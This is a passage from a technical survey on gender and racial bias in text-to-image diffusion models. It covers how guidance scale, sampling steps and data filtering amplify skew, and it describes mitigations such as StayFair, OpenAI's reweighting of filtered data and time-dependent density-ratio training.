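
| Men, empty prompt | Men, scale 1 | Men, scale 3 | Men, scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 50% | 69.2% | 93.3% |
| 40% | 45% | 55.2% | 75.6% |

The rows of the table show that guidance moves the gender share for an occupation away from that of the empty prompt. If the empty prompt is balanced, a 70 percent majority grows to nearly 100 percent. This is the usual pattern, which is why people say that guidance favours the majority. If the empty prompt yields 60 percent women, however, guidance can turn a small female majority for an occupation into a male one. Real shifts are usually smaller, because pictures of the same gender vary in how well they fit the prompt and real samplers do not reach the ideal distribution.

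Roos and colleagues tested the effect on data whose skew they could control. Their main dataset, Biased MNIST, consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has a usual colour, such as red for 0, and a chosen share ρ of its pictures has that colour. These pictures are called bias-aligned, and the rest are called bias-conflicting. A program can read the background colour from the pixels, which avoids most of the problems of labelling faces.

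In a version with two digits and two colours, ρ rose with the guidance scale. It was below its training-data value at low scales and above it at high scales, so the same trained model could reduce bias or amplify it. In the version with ten colours, about 90 percent of the training pictures of the digit 9 had a grey background, but grey disappeared at a high guidance scale. This happened because guidance pushes the output away from the average of all the classes, and grey lies in the middle of the colour range. The share of women falls in the third row of the table for the same reason.

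In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of guidance from that of the model more cleanly. They trained a diffusion model on red and green digits, with the share of red ranging from 20 to 80 percent depending on the digit. At guidance scale 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points, and the gap widened as the scale rose. About two thirds of the widening occurred between the two lowest scales they tested. They also guided the same model with two separate classifiers, one trained on the original data and one on data with the colours reversed, and these pushed its output in opposite directions. Some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues could not explain may therefore come from guidance, since they tested each model under fixed sampling settings.

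The same pattern appears in full-size generators. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women at low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance tended to lower the share of women when it started below about 61 percent and to raise it when it started above. The dividing line was about 63 percent in FLUX.2, a newer generator. There, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2 percent of cases where that majority was male, but in only 39.6 percent where it was female. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the dividing lines moved to 52 and 50 percent, which is good evidence that the empty prompt had caused the asymmetry.

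The empty prompt leans female in these two models, which is odd because web data generally shows more men than women. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective, but this is a guess because neither training set is public. If they did add women to the data as a whole, this has reduced the number of women in generated images of many occupations at the guidance scales people use. Balancing each occupation separately would avoid this only if the empty prompt was also balanced.

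### Sampling steps and injected noise

The number of sampling steps can affect bias as well as speed and image quality. Roos and colleagues varied it from 6 to 250 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, keeping the weights and the prompt ("A portrait photo of a lawyer") the same and using a sampler that adds no noise of its own. The share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, while the share of women fell from 5.1 to 1.3 percent, about a quarter of its former level. At 50 steps, a common setting, the share of men was already 98 percent. The skew kept rising after the study's score for image quality had levelled off early.

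Sampling error can't account for the change, since even the setting with the fewest usable pictures had 673, which gives a margin of error below one percentage point. Labelling errors are a more serious possibility. A vision-language model labelled the gender in each picture, and pictures made in very few steps are of lower quality. If the model mislabelled 4 percent of both men and women at the lowest setting and none at the highest, the share of men would appear to rise from 94.8 to 98.7 percent even if it was actually 98.7 percent at both. Roos and colleagues found that noise in real photographs barely affected the gender labels, but they didn't check whether the labels were equally reliable at every number of steps.

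At least part of the effect seems to be real, since ρ also rose with the number of steps on the digits, where colours are easy to label. The size of the effect is less clear. Roos and colleagues report a range from 0.46 to 0.74 from the steps alone, but the plot they cite for it runs only from 0.984 to 1.

They also trained a model on BFFHQ, a set of faces in which most of the women are young and most of the men are old. ρ again rose with the number of steps, but it is uncertain whether the model amplified the bias in its data, because the paper gives the dataset's ρ as 0.95 in the text and in one plot, and as 0.995 in two other captions. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024) and *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) both put the bias-conflicting share of BFFHQ at 0.5 percent, which matches 0.995. Roos and colleagues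 may have used two versions of the dataset, or one figure may be a mistake. The values in the plot marked 0.95 lie between about 0.93 and 0.96. If the dataset's ρ is 0.95, the model reduces the bias at low step counts and amplifies it at high ones, but if it is 0.995, the model reduces the bias throughout.

The third setting is the fresh noise that some samplers add between steps. In the digit experiments, more injected noise meant a higher ρ, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more of the rare pictures. Noise injected above 40 or below 5, on a scale that runs from 80 down to 0, made almost no difference. Above 40 the background colour is probably still undecided, and below 5 it is already fixed. One passage in the paper recommends adding noise early to reduce bias, but the team's measurements do not support this.

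Roos and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for both results. With few steps, the sampler makes large numerical errors early on, which move some images away from the common pairings. Later steps repair the image but don't restore the common pairing. Injected noise can move an image from one path to another, and because most paths lead to the usual pairing, most of these moves do too. This would explain why noise restores the skew the model learned, but not why the output becomes more skewed than that. The explanation also fits the small models better than Stable Diffusion. For the digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler injected noise, whereas in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without noise.

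If bias depends on the sampler, it is unclear which level of bias to attribute to the model. Roos and colleagues propose using the level at a very large number of steps, where numerical errors are smallest. By that standard, a quick test with few steps understates the bias the model has learned. Using fewer steps also does little to reduce bias, since almost 95 percent of the lawyers were still men at the most favourable setting.

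### Keeping the shares steady

Users often change the guidance scale, and Kim and colleagues wanted the mix of people in generated images to stay the same when they do. They divide total bias into model bias, the gap between a group's target share and its actual share at a reference scale, and guidance bias, the further change when the user picks another scale. If the target is 50 percent men, and a model draws 60 percent men at the reference scale and 75 percent at the user's scale, model bias is 10 points and guidance bias is 15 points.

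Their method, StayFair, works on the second part by changing the empty prompt. In the two-group formula, the ratio stays the same at every scale if the empty prompt and the real prompt start with the same ratio. StayFair moves the empty prompt's embedding along the direction between "female" and "male":

E(∅_y) = E(∅) + α(y) · [E(male) − E(female)] / ‖E(male) − E(female)‖

Here E is the text encoder, y is the prompt, and α(y) sets the direction and size of the shift. For an occupation that guidance makes more male, a positive α makes the empty prompt lean male too, so guidance has less of a gender difference to exaggerate. For each prompt, a search finds the α that brings the gender shares at the lowest and highest guidance scales closest together. The model's weights do not change, so this is an inference-time mitigation.

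The team tested 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with 100 pictures per scale and three random seeds. They also tested an older form of guidance that uses a separate classifier, which StayFair trains to produce the same distribution of scores for men and women. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest share of women across scales, and a comparable measure for race.

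| Test | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, with a classifier | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| Blond faces, with a classifier | 39.2 | 12.4 |
| FLUX.2, occupations | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with edited attention layers, occupations | 13.2 | 7.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a fine-tuned text encoder, occupations | 19.3 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, occupations, four racial groups | 20.2 | 16.0 |

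The gains were largest with a classifier, where the team could train directly for equal scores. Shifting the empty prompt is a cruder correction, but it cut the drift in gender by about half and hardly changed the image quality scores. The improvement for race was much smaller, because one direction between two groups can't easily correct the shares of four groups.

A gender share that stays steady across guidance scales can still be very unequal. In FLUX.2, the largest gap from parity at any of the five scales fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points on average. A 36-point gap means 86 percent of the people are the same gender. For the model with the fine-tuned encoder, the average gap barely changed, from 14.1 to 13.8 points. StayFair prevents guidance from adding to the model's bias, but removing the remaining bias requires changes to the data, retraining or some other mitigation.

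The search also takes a lot of computation, because it needs many pictures for every new prompt. A faster version uses ten test pictures to pick α from a table of earlier results. On prompts absent from the table, it reduced the range in Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 to 8.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the full search. It sometimes chose a shift in the wrong direction, which can make the bias worse.

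Kim and colleagues tried fine-tuning the text encoder at many guidance scales. Drawing a random scale at each training step cut the range from 19.3 to 12.0 points but raised the average gap from 14.1 to 16.5. Training a separate model for each scale lowered the average gap slightly, to 13.6, but left a range of 17.9 because the models' errors went in different directions.

### Comparing a debiased model with its baseline

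An original model and its debiased version should be compared using the same sampler, number of steps, injected noise and guidance scale. Suppose a team samples the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 with many steps and finds 98.7 percent male lawyers, then samples the debiased version with few steps and finds 94.9 percent. The debiasing would appear to have lowered the share by 3.8 points, even if the change in steps caused the whole difference. Roos and colleagues call for more careful baselines for this reason. Using figures from another paper as a baseline is risky even when the model is the same, because the sampling settings may differ.

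Even when the settings match, a comparison at a single guidance scale could favour one method over another. Kim and colleagues tested two methods that steer each picture towards an assigned gender. Fair Diffusion lost its effect at high scales, while weak guidance failed at low ones. Researchers also choose different scales. *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which introduced weak guidance, used a default of 6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, and a default of 4 for two later versions. Kim and colleagues treat 7.5 as the default for version 1.5.

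Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose judging a model by its largest gap over a set of scales fixed in advance. They reuse the same starting noise at each scale. This makes the comparison fairer, because the starting noise also affects who appears: Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, found regions of it that tend to produce minority groups. For K scales and N pictures at each, Rahman and colleagues give the margin on the largest gap as

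ε = √[ln(2K/α) / (2N)]

where α is the accepted chance of error, unrelated to the α in StayFair. With five scales, 100 pictures at each and a 5 percent chance of error, the margin is 16 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,950 pictures per scale, or nearly 15,000 for one prompt. The formula is cautious, but it shows why few papers test this way. To save computing time, Rahman and colleagues train a small model on recorded denoising runs and use it to predict the shares at each scale. Such predictions still need checking against real pictures.

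Researchers often use CLIP to check that a debiased model still follows the prompt, but Kuchlous and colleagues found that CLIP's bias can lower the scores of balanced models. For example, if CLIP rates a picture of a male nurse as a poorer match for "nurse", a model that draws more male nurses will score lower even though it follows the prompt just as well.

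## What filters remove from the training data, and how reweighting repairs it

Developers filter web data before they train an image generator on it. Some filters target sexual or violent images, others target captions that do not fit their pictures, and others target pictures of poor quality. None of them targets gender or race, but a filter that keeps a larger share of one group than of another still changes the mix of people the model learns from. If a filter keeps a fraction k_m of the pictures of men and k_w of the pictures of women, then

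(men / women) after = (men / women) before × (k_m / k_w)

A filter that keeps 95 percent of the images of men and 90 percent of the images of women raises the ratio of men to women by about 6 percent. A filter that keeps 15 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women raises it by 50 percent, although the gap is 5 percentage points in both cases. The same gap therefore skews the ratio more when the filter discards most of the data.

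### The DALL·E 2 experiment

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To remove graphic violence and sexual content, the company trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, then improved them by having people label images the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones, because it's easier to train a model on something new later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

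To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended, but it also drew fewer women for some prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

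OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filters removed more images of women than of men. Web images may show women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women more readily than harmless pictures of men. A better classifier would fix only the second problem. OpenAI did not measure the two effects separately, but since most of the removed images were harmless, biased errors could account for much of the loss.

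Each image came with a caption, so OpenAI could estimate the filters' effect by counting words. The filters used only the images, yet they reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. In the formula above, k_m / k_w is 0.94 / 0.86, or about 1.09. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 47.8 percent of their combined uses afterwards.

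A drop of about two points can't explain why the filtered model drew almost only male chief executives. Classifier-free guidance wouldn't explain it either if the filter removed women evenly across all subjects. The ratio of men to women would then rise by 9 percent for both the empty prompt and "a ceo", and, in the idealised formula for guidance, by the same 9 percent at every guidance scale. That would turn 70 percent men into 72 percent. The filter may have removed far more women from the pictures relevant to this prompt than from the data as a whole. OpenAI published no counts for the prompt, so it may also have looked at only a few images.

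Removing images of people from the training data does not remove gender stereotypes, because a model can still learn them from pictures of toys and their captions. *GLIDE* (2021) describes a small version of its model, built for public release and trained on data filtered to remove images of people. In tests it produced no recognisable humans, but the prompt "toys for girls" still gave more pink toys and stuffed animals than "toys for boys". Guidance strengthened the model's biases.

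### Weighting the images that remain

OpenAI's repair, called reweighting, leaves the removed images out and makes some of the remaining ones count more during training. OpenAI illustrates it with cats and dogs. Suppose a data set has 200 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves 100 cats and 50 dogs, so a model trained on the filtered set would draw about twice as many cats as dogs. Multiplying the training loss of every dog photo by 2 has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance.

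Real data has no ready-made list of the categories that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore adapted a method from Choi and colleagues (2019) that finds the weights automatically. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered sets, and had it estimate which set each image came from. Let p_u(x) be the frequency of images like x in the unfiltered set and p_f(x) their frequency in the filtered set. Bayes' rule gives

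P(unfiltered | x) = p_u(x) / [p_u(x) + p_f(x)]

P(filtered | x) = p_f(x) / [p_u(x) + p_f(x)]

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominators and leaves the training weight:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = p_u(x) / p_f(x)

If the classifier puts the probability that an image came from the unfiltered set at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered set, so each remaining one counts four times in the loss. Summed over all kinds of image, the weighted loss on the filtered set equals the ordinary loss on the unfiltered set:

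Σ p_f(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ p_u(x) · loss(x)

This holds only if some images of every kind pass the filter. If the filter removes a kind completely, as it should with explicit images, there are none left to weight more heavily. The method can therefore restore the balance between men and women without bringing back the explicit images.

For the cats and dogs, the calculation looks like this:

| Animal | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Photos left × weight |
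|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Dog | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 75 |

The weight for dogs is again twice the weight for cats.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Suppose the filter keeps a fraction K of all images, and the classifier has learned exactly which ones. Each surviving image's share of the filtered set is 1/K times its share of the original set, so every image gets the same weight, K, and reweighting has no effect. A cruder classifier detects that dogs have become rarer but can't separate the dogs the filter removes from those it keeps, so it gives the surviving dogs a higher weight. OpenAI used a linear probe, a single trained layer that takes a small CLIP model's representation of the image as its input, so the correction can work only along distinctions that this CLIP model captures.

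OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights. The model's output on the prompts that had revealed the problem came much closer to the unfiltered model's. The company also repeated the word count, giving each caption the weight of its image. The 14 percent drop for "woman" shrank to 1 percent, and the 6 percent drop for "man" became a 1 percent rise. (OpenAI's text names the words in the opposite order, but the earlier figures show which is which.) If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would now make up 49.5 percent of their mentions, up from 47.8 percent before reweighting.

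The word count is a fairly independent check because the weights came from the images alone. But it measures only the training data, and OpenAI gave no figures for the people in the generated pictures. Reweighting also can't restore the variety that a filter removes. If a filter wrongly discards many pictures of female swimmers, higher weights for other women can bring back the number of women but not the swimmers. This could leave depiction bias even where the counts match.

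Very large weights may also make a model reproduce its training images. OpenAI found that its models sometimes did this with images that had many near-duplicates in the data, and giving an image a large weight is like adding many exact copies of it. A weight of 4 is probably harmless, but a rare group that loses nearly all its images to the filter would need a much larger one.

Even perfect reweighting would only restore the bias of the unfiltered data. The unfiltered model already drew more male than female chief executives, and the repaired model should do the same. OpenAI acknowledged this and described the original bias as a harder problem it was still studying. Reducing that bias with the same formula would require replacing the unfiltered set with a balanced one.

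### Looser filters in DALL·E 3

The other option is to remove fewer harmless images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexual and hateful images. This enlarged the training set and, according to OpenAI, reduced the bias against generating women. The company again attributed this bias to sexualised images of women in web data and possible bias in the classifiers.

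OpenAI published no comparison of the model before and after this change, and its other results don't show how well the change worked because they don't isolate the effect of the filters. During early testing, the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly White, young and female. But in a later test, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), 86 percent of the people it generated were male. The early images came from users' own requests, while the later test used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts also affected the later results.

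A looser filter might also make a model less safe. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the safety benefit of filtering by training the same generator on data sets with different shares of unsafe images. A classifier flagged 1.2 percent of the 7.94 million synthetic images in their main set as unsafe. Removing them lowered the share of unsafe output from 20.6 to 16.6 percent, with no measurable loss of image quality. Nine tenths of the test prompts were designed to provoke unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the output was unsafe with or without filtering.

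A much stricter filter, which dropped any image flagged by at least one of four classifiers, discarded another 14.7 percent of the data but lowered the unsafe share only to 13.6 percent. This result supports OpenAI's move to narrower filters, since a broad one can discard a lot of data for a modest gain in safety.

A filter's effect also depends on which images it removes. Weapons accounted for 37.5 percent of the unsafe training images but only 0.8 of the roughly 4 points that unsafe data added to the output. Nudity accounted for 27.9 percent of the images and 1.8 points. Filtering nudity therefore improves safety more per image removed than filtering weapons does. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, filtering nudity is also likely to remove more women than men, so a narrower filter reduces the conflict between safety and gender balance but doesn't eliminate it.

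Friedrich and colleagues focused on safety and image quality rather than on who appeared in the pictures. They have released the trained models and generated images to researchers, who could now count which people appear. Because the models differ only in their training data, this count would be a cleaner test than OpenAI's anecdote about chief executives, although it would still concern mostly synthetic images.

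### The CLIP filter in DataComp

Safety filters usually remove a few percent of the data, but filters that check whether images match their captions can remove most of it. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined one such filter in *Who's in and who's out?*. They used the small version of the data pool from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of building image-text data sets. The filter worked like LAION's and kept the 30 percent of the pool's 12.8 million pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

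Hong and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of a group's images that survive filtering. They used Amazon's Rekognition software to label perceived gender in about 11,000 images that each showed a single face. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for faces labelled male than for faces labelled female. Filtering raised the male share of faces from 58.7 to 62.1 percent, so male faces outnumbered female faces by 63.9 percent, up from 42.1 percent.

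The CLIP filter raised the ratio of men to women by 15 percent, compared with 9 percent in the captions for DALL·E 2. The gap between men and women was smaller in percentage points, but it changed the ratio more because the filter kept only about a quarter of the faces. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which an already underrepresented group loses a larger share of its images.

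They checked the result with a second method, which compared CLIP's representation of each face with its representations of portraits of people who had reported their own gender and race. The pass rates below come from this method, except those for all pairs and for English captions.

| Group | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Pairs with English captions | 48% |
| Faces labelled male | 28% |
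| Faces labelled female | 25% |
| Faces labelled Black and male | 35% |
| Faces labelled Black and female | 29% |

With this method, 847 of 3,070 male faces and 608 of 2,444 female faces passed. The male pass rate was 2.7 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The gap is in the same direction as with Rekognition, but its size is uncertain.

The gender imbalance varied with age. Among the youngest faces, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and passed filtering more often. From about age 20 the pattern reversed, and women in their sixties were rarer than men of that age and less likely to pass. A curator who corrected only the overall gender ratio could add more young women while leaving older women scarce.

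The amplification did not extend consistently to race. White people made up 66.8 percent of the labelled faces before filtering, but they passed the filter at a lower rate than Latino and Black people. Asian people had the lowest pass rate. The racial labels are also less trustworthy than in an ordinary audit, because they came from CLIP's representations and CLIP was also the filter. A face that CLIP represents poorly could receive both a wrong label and a low score.

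Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity terms, although CLIP was not trained to detect offensive content. English made up 35.5 percent of captions before filtering. Its pass rate was 48 percent, which implies a share of about 57 percent afterwards. Many non-Western languages started with small shares and lost a larger proportion of their captions than English did. Websites from non-Western countries also tended to have lower pass rates.

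Captions that mentioned a woman had a high pass rate, 61 percent, even though women's faces had a lower one. Both can be true because many pictures of women have captions that do not mention gender, and a search for English words mostly finds English captions, which pass more often. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women, while captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned men. The filter therefore strengthens some stereotyped associations between words and gender.

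Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP rejects an image because of the person in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful image descriptions, and even an unbiased filter would then keep more of their pictures. The training set becomes less balanced either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A fairer scoring model would help if CLIP scores images of certain people too low, and better captions would help if the descriptions are poor.

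The audit also did not include training a generator on the filtered and unfiltered versions of the data set. A less balanced data set does not necessarily make every gender-related error worse, since CLIP selection raised accuracy on the hair-colour test in the survey by Sarridis and colleagues.

### Selecting for beauty

A filter for visual appeal can shift the gender balance the other way. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gives each image a score for how attractive people would find it, and its selections went into the training of early versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. For each identity term, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and a high score:

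PMI = log [P(term and high score) / (P(term) · P(high score))]

The result is zero if captions with the term are selected as often as chance would predict, positive if more often and negative if less often. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top set. The filter tended to exclude images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. Only 102 captions in the top set contained "gay" or "gays", 20 contained "lesbian" or "lesbians", and none contained "non-binary".

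Adding pictures of women does not necessarily reduce bias. Taylor and colleagues argue that the aesthetic predictor reproduces the male gaze of Western art, in which women appear mainly as something to look at. Its scores reflect the taste of the people whose ratings trained it, mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. If a safety filter removes images of women and an aesthetic filter then favours images of women, the dataset could end up with a balanced gender count but a disproportionate share of women the predictor rates as attractive.

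This remains a hypothesis because the audit covered captions and scores, not how women looked or what they were doing. The top set is also small, and researchers often use it for fine-tuning rather than the main training run, so the audit doesn't show how far the predictor shifted the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's main training data.

### What developers disclose now

Reports on newer commercial models include little data for similar calculations. The 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator has the most data on the people depicted. OpenAI found that when prompts asked for an individual, 79 percent of the people generated were male, compared with 86 percent for DALL·E 3. The share of White people fell from 90 to 67 percent. But only 46 percent of the prompts produced more than one gender in 20 attempts.

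OpenAI planned to improve these results by rebalancing its data with more diverse examples in post-training, the stage after the main training run. The company did not say how many examples it would add or which groups they would show. It also gave no figures on what its filters had removed from the original data.

OpenAI's next reports were less specific about bias. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no section on training data and no results on gender or race. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content, but does not mention demographic balance. Both contain detailed tables on how often the safety systems catch forbidden images.

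Google's documents describe data processing in similarly general terms. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists the removal of unsafe, violent and low-quality images. Google also removed AI-generated images, partly to keep the model from learning their biases, and gave similar images less weight. This reweighting corrects for repetition, and would help balance demographic groups only if the overrepresented groups also had more near-duplicates.

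Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for details of data processing. That card describes deduplication and the filtering of irrelevant, pornographic and violent material, but gives no pass rates for different groups. The later *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card also refers readers to the card for its underlying model.

The companies may still measure and correct the effects of their filters without publishing the results. They could at least publish a word count, since OpenAI needed only a few minutes of computing for the one that showed the 14 and 6 percent drops.

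## Retraining and fine-tuning when the original data is itself imbalanced

OpenAI could repair the damage from its filters because it still had the unfiltered data to compare with. If web data was imbalanced from the start, no fairer version of it exists, so a developer who wants a fairer model must define the target distribution another way. They can use either a reference set, which is a small, balanced collection of images, or a stated ratio, such as half men and half women.

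### Weighting by a reference set

*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) combines a large biased dataset with a small reference set. Training on the reference set alone would produce a balanced model that draws poor pictures, because it has too few examples, while training on both sets with equal weights would produce good pictures but keep most of the bias. The paper therefore weights each image in the large set by the density ratio that OpenAI later used, with the reference set in place of the unfiltered data, and gives each reference image a weight of 1. Nobody has to label gender or race in either set, because the classifier that estimates the weights only learns which set an image came from.

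Suppose the large set contains 40,000 faces, 80 percent of them women, and the reference set is evenly split. The ideal weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for each woman and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for each man. The two groups then count equally, but at a price. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted images a weighted set is worth with

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

which gives 25,600 here. If 90 percent of the faces are women, n_eff falls to 14,400. Each of the 4,000 men then counts five times, but the model still has only 4,000 pictures from which to learn what men look like.

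Choi and colleagues tested the method on celebrity faces with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the older type of generator that includes StyleGAN2. With one skewed attribute, weighting reduced bias by 49.3 percent on average in the more skewed of two settings and by 23.9 percent in the other. With several skewed attributes, the reduction was 32.5 percent. At least half of the baseline's bias therefore remained. They also tried training the model with a label for the set each picture came from, then generating pictures with the reference label. This worked less well, probably because a single label carries too little information about how the two sets differ.

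### Why one weight per image can fail

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na et al., 2024) applied the same weights to diffusion models and found them badly wrong. In one test on faces, the biased set was 80 percent female and the reference set was balanced, so the ideal weights were 0.625 and 2.5, as in the example above. The classifier instead gave more than 75 percent of the biased images a weight below 0.01. Most of the biased set therefore had almost no effect on training, and the model overfitted to the smaller reference set.

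The classifier was too confident. With few reference images and many pixels, it can tell the two sets apart by details unrelated to gender. The problem also affects GANs, since a weighted GAN did far worse than an unweighted one in the same study. OpenAI had avoided this overconfidence by using a deliberately crude classifier and two very large sets. Kim, Na and colleagues used a powerful classifier for both their own method and the fixed weights, so their comparison may make fixed weights look worse than they are. They did try softening the weights by raising them to a power below 1, which improved the images but increased bias.

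Their solution uses the noise that diffusion training already adds. Noise blurs the details that separate the two sets, so a classifier that compares noisy images makes less extreme judgements. At each noise level t, it estimates a new ratio

w_t(x_t) = p_ref,t(x_t) / p_bias,t(x_t)

where x_t is the noisy image and the two densities describe the reference and biased sets after the same amount of noise. At high noise, almost every weight is close to 1. In a toy example with two clusters of points, the total error of these ratios over all noise levels was 39.1 percent of the error from using the noise-free ratio throughout.

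The training objective is

L = ½ ∫ E[λ(t) · w_t(x_t) · ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) − ∇ log w_t(x_t)‖²] dt

Here x_0 is the clean training image, λ(t) sets how much each noise level counts, and s_θ is the network's estimate of the score. The score is the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable, and a network that predicts noise also predicts the score, up to a scaling factor. Ordinary training uses only the term ∇ log p(x_t | x_0), which points back towards the training image, and so learns the score of the biased data. The last term corrects it, because

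∇ log p_ref,t = ∇ log p_bias,t + ∇ log w_t

If the classifier were perfect, minimising this objective would give the same model as training on unlimited balanced data.

Most of the improvement comes from the correction. A weight that depends only on the noisy image changes how much an error there matters, but not which answer is best, so time-dependent weights alone can't remove the bias from an ideal network. Kim, Na and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of a full balanced dataset. A lower FID means the two are more alike. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the FID was 12.99 with neither part, 13.27 with the weights alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both.

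### The size of the reference set

The next table gives the FID for FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. The biased set had 40,000 images, and the reference set had 500 or 5,000.

| Training method | 80% women, 500 | 80% women, 5,000 | 90% women, 500 | 90% women, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 12.69 | 6.22 | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| Both sets, equal weights | 7.29 | 4.88 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
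| One weight per image | 11.30 | 5.50 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Time-dependent method | 7.10 | 4.49 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

Giving each image a fixed weight produced a worse score than weighting all images equally in three of the four settings. The time-dependent method scored best in all four, but with 500 reference images and 80 percent women, it improved on equal weights by only 0.19. The gain grew with the size of the reference set. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images in the biased set, it rose from about 1.5 points with 500 reference images to 3.3 with 5,000. With 5,000 reference images, fixed weights did almost as well as the time-dependent method, scoring 4.28 against 4.06 (lower is better).

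FID depends on how sharp and varied the images are as well as how balanced the groups are, so it can't show how much bias remains. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs whose natural imbalance they left in place, Kim, Na and colleagues counted the people in each group. The target was 25 percent for each group, and the reference set had 8,140 images, 5 percent the size of the full set.

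| Group | Biased data | Trained on biased data | One weight per image | Time-dependent method | Reference set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hair not black | 46.5% | 42.8% | 34.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Men, hair not black | 29.6% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 27.8% | 29.8% |
| Women, black hair | 11.5% | 13.0% | 17.1% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| Men, black hair | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 21.1% | 22.9% |

With the time-dependent method, the groups' shares were on average 4.4 points away from 25 percent, down from 11.4. Women made up 51.1 percent of the images, so counting gender alone would not have revealed the remaining shortage of people with black hair. Training on the reference set alone reduced the average distance slightly further, to 3.9 points, but gave a worse FID (2.82 against 2.40). Since that model had seen only balanced data, part of the remaining gap probably comes from the network or from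 the classifier used to count the groups.

The classifier can also steer an ordinary biased model during sampling, without retraining it. On CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, the best FID from steering was 12.15, compared with 12.99 for the uncorrected model and 11.51 for the retrained one. Steering took almost three times as long per image, while the retrained model sampled at normal speed.

These datasets consist of images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, without captions. For a text-to-image test, Kim, Na and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for the prompt "nurse" with about 50 reference images. In their examples, the original model produced only women, while the tuned model also produced men. They published sample pictures but no counts, so it's unclear how many of the tuned model's nurses were male. They also didn't compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images,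 so it's unclear whether the new objective was responsible for the change. A developer using this method would also need a reference set for every prompt that matters.

### Tuning towards a stated ratio

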